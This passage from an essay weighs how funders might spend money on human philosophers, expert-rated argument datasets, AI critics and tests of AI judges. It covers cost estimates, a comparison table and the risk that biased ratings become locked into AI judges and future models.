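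One good class may not be typical. *Change my mind* (University of Queensland, 2025) describes a review of 53 studies of such teaching, which found that it can work but usually has modest effects. The four errors also have little to do with moral judgement, though a supervisor who has learned to ask about alternatives might be quicker to ask what fish farms would use instead of insects.

Dataset costs are easier to estimate. Cooper and colleagues had collected roughly 2,000 ratings by August 2026. If an expert costs $100 an hour and needs half an hour per rating (both guesses), that many ratings would cost about $100,000. Once the ratings exist, testing AI judges costs little more, because the same arguments can be reused for each new model.

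The table gives rough judgements, with early overtaking meaning about year 2 and late overtaking about year 8:

| Project | Cost | Lead time | Early overtaking | Late overtaking | No overtaking in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long specialist training | High | Five years or more | Low, apart from lasting skills | Medium | High |
| Short judge training | Low | Weeks to months | Medium, if it teaches lasting skills | Medium to high, if it works for ethics | Medium to high |
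| Expert-rated datasets | Medium | Months | High at first, then mostly a record of human views | High, with regular additions | High |
| AI critics | Low for outside funders | Months | High, if their mistakes differ from the writer's | High | High, with experts to judge the objections |
| Tests of AI judges | Low | Weeks to months | High, but limited to errors people can plant or recognise | High | High |

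AI critics score well on every criterion, but AI companies already have commercial reasons to build them. Few companies have an equally strong reason to publish their judges' failures on ethical questions, or to pay Confucian scholars and Catholic theologians to rate arguments. Public and charitable money would therefore achieve more if spent on those two kinds of work.

### Obsolete experts and frozen mistakes

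The best objection to spending more on people is that a student who starts a doctorate now and finishes in about 2032 may have obsolete skills by then, however useful philosophers are today. A funder can reduce this risk by paying for existing philosophers' time and by teaching new ones to audit an AI and keep it on the question. But if those skills also have little value by then, much of the money will have been wasted.

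Automation could also fail in a way that is harder to see. Suppose that in 2027 a panel of experts gives low ratings to arguments on behalf of insects, because few of its members take insects seriously. A developer trains an AI judge on those ratings, and new models are then rewarded for discounting such arguments. By 2035, every model treats insect suffering as a side issue, and every AI judge scores this well. Testing the judges against the 2027 ratings would show excellent agreement and miss the mistake, because the ratings contain it too. Only someone able to argue that the panel was wrong could expose the mistake, and by then few such people might be left, or nobody might listen to them.

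Relatedly, Carlsmith thinks it could be catastrophic if AIs' wrong answers to some ethical and political questions became locked in or went uncorrected for too long. This could happen even if AIs weren't certain of anything false, since they might give some views less weight than those views deserve.

One precaution is to keep collecting human ratings. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) cites work by Pan and colleagues, who want people to stay involved because human expectations of AI change over time. New raters could score some of the old arguments every year without seeing the earlier scores or an AI's opinion. If their scores drifted from the earlier ones, a panel would have to work out whether people had learned something or merely followed a fashion. Raters who had absorbed their views from AI would be little help with this, so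 some should have learned moral philosophy largely without AI.

Training too few philosophers could leave a moral mistake in place for decades, whereas the waste from training too many is limited to a known amount of money and several years of some people's lives. That is a reason to keep specialist training going even for someone who expects AI to overtake human philosophers early. It is not a reason to expand training greatly, because noticing a mistake in the ratings takes far fewer people than reading every report.

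A funder with a few million dollars could start by paying existing philosophers from several moral traditions to rate arguments and test AI judges on them. Its next priority would be to run a randomised trial of short training for human judges, while keeping doctoral programmes at roughly their present size. If trained people in the trial stopped outperforming untrained ones on reports from newer models, the funder should move money out of teaching people to judge arguments and into auditing and recording people's values. If AI judges kept failing on arguments from traditions that their raters didn't know, it should pay to train more specialists in those traditions, even though the training would take years.
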